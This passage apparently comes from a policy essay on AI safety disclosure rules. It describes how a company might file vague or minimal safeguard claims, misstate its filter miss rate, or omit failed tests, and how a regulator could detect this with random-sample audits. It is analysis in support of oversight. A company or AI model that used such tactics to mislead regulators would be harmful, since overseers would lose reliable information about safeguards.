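Suppose a filer writes, "We use multi-layered safeguards that extensive testing has shown to be effective." An official could reject this statement without proving that the model is dangerous, because nobody could design a test from it and it reports no attempts, failures or limitations. The same statement might well be enough under California's current law.

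A cleverer company would fill in every paragraph while committing itself to very little. It might describe its classifier over ten pages, test it on only 20 dangerous prompts and report no failures. The clause requires it to state the number of prompts, so a statistician could point out that 20 clean results are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14 per cent. The company might also openly choose a low standard. Disclosure would reveal this but not correct it, so the regulator would need to use its power to set a minimum.

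A dishonest filer is harder to stop. Suppose a company claims that its filter misses 1 per cent of dangerous requests when the true figure is 5 per cent. An evaluator runs 300 prompts drawn at random from the company's own test set and opens an inquiry if nine or more get through. This test would catch the false claim about 96 per cent of the time. If the company's filter did miss only 1 per cent, the test would wrongly trigger an inquiry less than once in 200 times. Using the company's prompts avoids an argument about whether the outside test was harder, but the evaluator should also add new ones in case the company trained its filter on the old set.

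This check works only on measurable claims. If the company left out a test that went badly, the filing would look complete, and repeating the reported tests would not reveal the omission. Paragraph 3 makes that omission a violation even if the safeguard turns out to be adequate, much as Fiat Chrysler broke the law by not listing its software. An embedded evaluator could find the missing test by comparing the filing with the company's test logs, but an outside auditor who sees only what the company hands over may have to wait for an employee to come forward.
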